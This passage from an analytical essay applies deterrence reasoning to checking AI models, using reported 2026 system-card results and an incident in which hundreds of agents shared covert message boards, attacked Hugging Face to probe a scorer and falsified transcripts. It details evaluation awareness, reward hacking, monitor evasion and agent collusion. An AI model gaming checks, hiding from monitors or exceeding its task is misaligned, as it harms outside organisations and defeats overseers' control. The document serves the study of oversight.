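Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks mentions this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments also haven't defined a major operation or said how much a person must do. Satellites can record a missile launch, but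 they can't show how long an officer spent studying the AI system's recommendation before approving it.

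## What changes when the checked party can adapt

Arms inspectors expect the other side to study their methods and look for gaps. But their calculations still depend on three assumptions: that the other side cannot tell which cases will be checked, that it has something to lose, and that the inspectors will recognise a violation when they see one. All three are less likely to hold when the checked party is a capable AI model.

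### When a model recognises a check

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Even a model that recognises only some tests can defeat a set of checks that appears strict enough.

In the deterrence example, where a violator gained 1 if undetected and lost 9 if caught, any detection probability above 10 per cent made violating unprofitable. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 of every 1,000 cases and catches every violation in the cases she checks. Her detection probability is 20 per cent, twice what she needs. But if the model recognises 60 per cent of the checks, it can comply in those 120 cases. The other 80 checks look like ordinary work, and so do the 800 cases she leaves alone. When a case looks ordinary, the chance that she is checking it is

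80 / (80 + 800) = 9.1 per cent

This is just below the threshold, so the model can now expect a small gain from violating in those cases.

The calculation assumes that the model never mistakes ordinary work for a check. If it made that mistake in one unchecked case in ten, only 720 unchecked cases would look ordinary, and the chance that an ordinary-looking case was a check would rise to 80/800, or exactly 10 per cent. If it made the mistake more often, it would no longer gain from violating. A reviewer therefore benefits from making tests and ordinary work hard to tell apart, even if the model still recognises many of the tests.

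She could also check more cases, but this gets expensive as the model improves:

| Share of checks the model recognises | Share of cases she must check to deter it, with no false alarms |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | more than 10% |
| 60% | more than 22% |
| 90% | more than 53% |
| 99% | more than 92% |

If a model behaves better when it recognises a check, test results will also understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose it misbehaves in 5 per cent of the cases that look ordinary to it and never in those it recognises as checks. If it recognises 120 of a reviewer's 200 checks, she will find about four violations and estimate a rate of 2 per cent, while the rate in the unchecked cases is 5 per cent.

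Researchers cannot directly observe whether a model recognises a test, so they usually count how often it mentions one in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run. Such counts miss recognition that the model does not put into words. They also don't show whether the model would have acted differently if it had not noticed the test.

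The newest detailed figures come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to a coding agent and had Astra redo the last step of each, while another model simulated the tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76 per cent in the original work. A monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol.

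To check whether Astra behaved better only because it noticed the simulation more often, OpenAI left out the cases where either model's reasoning had mentioned a test. Astra still had 57 per cent fewer serious violations than Sol, compared with 53 per cent fewer in the full set. This is fairly good evidence that the improvement didn't come only from recognising the test, though either model could have recognised it without saying so.

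Apollo Research found much higher rates when it tested a near-final version of Astra over three days. In six environments designed to reveal deception and sabotage, Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6 per cent. In one environment, Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction. Ten thousand runs would normally give a tight bound on a failure rate, but that bound applies only to situations that look to the model like those runs.

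The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would attack targets outside its task. It gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated every response, so Astra could not reach a real system. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

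AISI reported in its own account on 28 September that Astra made such attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models did. In OpenAI's tests, however, Astra respected limits more often than Sol did, so a good result in one set of tests may not carry over to another.

In the AISI tests, Astra's reasoning often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes identified actual flaws in the simulation. If the model attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated, the tests reveal little about what it would do to a real company. But models can get this wrong. According to OpenAI's system card, models from other developers were involved in earlier security incidents in which they wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before they went beyond their task. In the deterrence example, false alarms helped the reviewer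 because they made the model more careful. But a model that is less careful when it suspects a simulation would do real damage whenever it mistook a real environment for a simulated one.

Models have also gone beyond their tasks outside simulations. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine evaluations had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". OpenAI later said that AISI had identified 19 events in that evaluation, which began on 25 July. According to OpenAI, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 involved one or more models from another company.

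Developers can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that earlier tests had missed and that appeared when employees used a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. The company reports that when the model improved on these tests, it also behaved more safely in use. The method is promising, but someone has to encounter a failure before it can become a test.

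### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations and had designed the controls to keep the agents off the internet. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, which was meant to isolate it from the others. But the sandboxes all fetched software from the same internal store, and agents discovered they could leave messages for each other there.

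Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model, and almost all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

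OpenAI had several warnings. Agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. On 26 June they gained administrator access to the software store, and on 4 July they used the store so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI investigated, fixed the flaw that had given them this access and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the old messages. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, but the agents still shared a store, and by the next evening they had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

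The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, a set of security tasks. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in it can't be attacked through the flaw the agent is supposed to use, which left many agents with an impossible task. They began looking for ways to get a passing score anyway, and used the message board to divide up the work. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly intended to find out how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

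The agents had already found a way to work out the answers, but they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had reached the right answer by a forbidden route. Hundreds of agents joined an attack on a real company largely to get past this check. OpenAI did not use such a scorer, so an agent could have passed by submitting its answer.

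This fits poorly with deterrence theory, in which a party that expects a check has a reason to comply. The agents expected a check and tried to fool it. Models other than the research model have also cheated. The Decoder reported that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models that AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks did so, in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs.

Some agents also found a way to make their transcripts show a different action from the one they took. Wijk and colleagues found clear cases in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These were small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators found no large-scale falsification, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

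The investigators could not run the research model. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though they said it had removed nothing important without an explanation. They also did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that guardrails the company uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is the company's own claim, and it is less reassuring because those guardrails were not running at the time.

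### What a model can lose or gain

Developers can give a model a lower score in training, restrict its access, retrain it or shut it down, but these penalties deter the model only if it acts to avoid them.

The ExploitGym agents acted as if a passing score was worth a great deal. But an agent with an impossible task was expected to fail anyway, so it may have had little to lose by getting caught. If *L*, the loss when caught, is close to zero, the probability of detection needed to deter a violation, *G*/(*G* + *L*), is close to 1.

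Wijk and colleagues also describe agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own task because the results would be useful to the group. One agent urged another to take part by pointing out that it no longer had a score to lose. Suppose an agent loses 9 if someone catches such an experiment, but each of 100 others gains 1 from it. If the agent counts their gains as its own, *G* is 100 and the threshold is 100/109, or 92 per cent. If it cared only about its own gain of 1, the threshold would be 10 per cent.

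Shutting down one copy may likewise deter very little if hundreds of others continue the work. Penalizing all copies would threaten a larger loss, but it would deter each copy only if that copy took into account what happens to the others. The Hugging Face agents did help one another, but that doesn't show they would have given up an attack to spare the group a penalty.

Developers can also change what the model tends to do. OpenAI says it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when training Astra. It then gave Astra very hard ExploitGym tasks, with an answer planted in a system that the model was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on such systems in 55.4 per cent of runs at the highest setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that two planted systems are limited evidence about other situations. Training can penalise only violations that someone detects,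 so it may also teach a model to avoid getting caught.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose basic legal rights, such as the right to make contracts and hold property, for future AI systems that have goals of their own. If people can switch such a system off whenever they like, and it can own nothing, it may have little reason to cooperate. The rights are meant to give it a reason by letting both sides profit from continued dealings.

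The deterrence formula shows why this might work. Let *C* be the value to the system of an arrangement it keeps unless someone catches it in a violation. The threshold becomes *G*/(*G* + *L* + *C*). With *G* = 1, *L* = 0 and *C* = 10, it is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, so a modest chance of detection would deter the system without any punishment.

The proposal is weaker where a system could gain far more from a violation than from honest trade, and owning property might help a hostile system prepare a violation. The proposal also depends on people keeping their promises and on the system expecting them to. If a developer often gives models invented scenarios, the models may mistake a genuine offer for another test.

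A smaller version would already be practical. The ExploitGym agents could pass only by producing an answer, even when the task was impossible. Evaluators could reward honesty by also giving credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. They would need to know which tasks are impossible, or agents could earn that credit by giving up on difficult ones.

### Checkers that are weaker or share the same faults

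A checker does not always have to be as capable as the party it checks. A gateway that compares refunds with a fixed limit works equally well however clever the agent is. The difference in ability matters when the checker must judge what an action means, such as whether a change to a program is a repair or sabotage.

Developers now use AI models for much of this work, and the checked model's written reasoning has been one of their best sources of evidence. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol read Astra's reasoning and inferred what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. Researchers then compared Sol's conclusions with the known facts. Astra's reasoning was less useful than Sol's own had been, mostly because it was shorter and more often left out the evidence a monitor needed. The difference largely disappeared when the reasoning was long, except in two of the tests.

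Astra also has more control than Sol over how it writes its reasoning. OpenAI asked the models to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process), Astra followed the instructions 60.9 per cent of the time and Sol 16.1 per cent. A model with that much control could more easily write misleading reasoning.

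OpenAI then told Astra to carry out sabotage without the monitors noticing. When monitors saw only a model's reasoning, Astra fooled them much more often than Sol did. A monitor built for the test that also saw Astra's actions caught nearly everything. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice did less well, and sometimes failed to raise the kind of alert that calls in the security team.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall. This is a fair point, since the ability to hide something is not evidence of a tendency to do it. But the system card mentions cases in which Astra tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew about the monitor. The Stack quoted Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying he was "deeply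 worried" by the trend and that monitoring of written reasoning has "no good substitute now".

Shared faults also limit the benefit of adding more AI checkers. Suppose each checker is a copy of one model and misses 20 per cent of violations, and 5 per cent of all violations look harmless to every copy. Even if their other misses are independent, two copies will both miss about 7 per cent of violations, and adding more copies cannot bring that below 5 per cent.

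Wijk and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in the Hugging Face investigation. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board, too many to read in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they worried that its summaries were too charitable. They did not notice Sol lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

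The investigators checked what they could by hand and said openly how much they had relied on the model, which was probably the best they could do in the time. A model from another developer might have had different faults, though models trained on similar material may make similar mistakes. A check based on different evidence is more reliable. For example, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the actions that had produced them, to estimate how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

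### Defences that do not rely on good behaviour

Limits on access work whatever the agent intends. An agent whose token allows one payment of 400 euros can't spend 9,000, even if it recognises every test and has nothing to lose. Such limits are safer than instructions. In the AISI tests, Astra still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs after its instructions ruled out the internet more clearly, which it could not have done without a connection.

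However, software has to enforce the limit, and a capable model can look for flaws in that software. The isolation of the Hugging Face agents was also a limit on access. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Strict limits also slow work down. In August OpenAI said that a significant number of its experiments remained paused until it had moved them to more secure systems.

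Independent layers of defence are meant to back each other up. If isolation fails, a monitor may still detect an attack, and if the monitor fails, the target can defend itself. Hugging Face eventually locked out the remaining agents, but most of the agents on the message board had already stopped for some other reason, so its defences came too late to prevent most of the attack.

Layers of protection can fail together because of a single decision. To measure what models can do in cyber tests, evaluators often switch off safeguards that would interfere. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. Security therefore depended more on isolation while the models were trying to break into systems. Multiplying the layers' failure rates from normal use would have greatly underestimated the chance that they would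 all fail.

Researchers can also look inside a model at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A separate program, called a classifier, can learn which patterns tend to accompany behaviour such as deception and raise an alert when they appear. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives to monitoring written reasoning, including monitoring activations. A model may recognise a test scenario from its wording, but it has no obvious way to tell which of its activations someone is reading, so these checks should be harder to anticipate than tests of behaviour.

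The weak point is interpreting the classifier's output. Researchers train a deception classifier on examples they know about, so it may miss kinds of deception they have not seen. It may also react to a model that is only writing a story about a liar. If developers train a model until the classifier stops raising alerts, the model may have stopped deceiving, or it may still deceive in ways the classifier no longer recognises.

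### Safety cases

Engineers in industries where failures can kill people have long combined different kinds of imperfect evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Researchers are now adapting the method to advanced AI.

A safety case breaks the main claim into smaller ones, gives the evidence for each and sets out what the evidence assumes. For a coding agent like Astra, part of it might look like this:

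| Claim | Possible evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely tries to exceed its task | 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated tasks | The agent recognised the simulation without mentioning it |
| If it tries, it cannot get out of its environment | Attempts by specialists to break out | A shared service that nobody counted as a connection |
| If it gets out, a monitor will notice | Tests in which a model tries to hide sabotage | A new model whose reasoning reveals less |
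| After an alert, staff will stop it in time | Drills, and records of earlier alerts | Earlier warnings that staff missed or ignored |

The structure shows how much depends on each claim. Suppose an agent tries to exceed its task once in 1,000 tasks, gets out in one attempt in 100, and the monitor misses one escape in ten. Multiplying these rates gives one unnoticed escape in a million tasks. If an overlooked connection lets every attempt succeed, the figure rises to one in 10,000. And if an agent capable of getting out is also good at hiding what it does, the monitor's usual detection rate overstates the chance of catching it.

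A safety case might have helped before the attack on Hugging Face. It would have had to state that the agents could not communicate, and the message boards that agents had used since May contradicted that claim. OpenAI repaired the software store before restarting its experiments, but a reviewer checking that claim might also have asked whether agents could leave messages in the new copy.

A safety case covers only the claims somebody thought to include, and the company that wants to release the model usually writes the case. The company may choose favourable tests or stop looking for problems once the case seems complete. Outside reviewers are most useful if they can reject the case and examine systems it doesn't mention, much as nuclear inspectors needed access to undeclared sites.

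The response to insufficient evidence also matters. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was holding back its largest planned training run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". This resembles zero trust because the run had to wait for evidence, but OpenAI itself would decide how much was enough.
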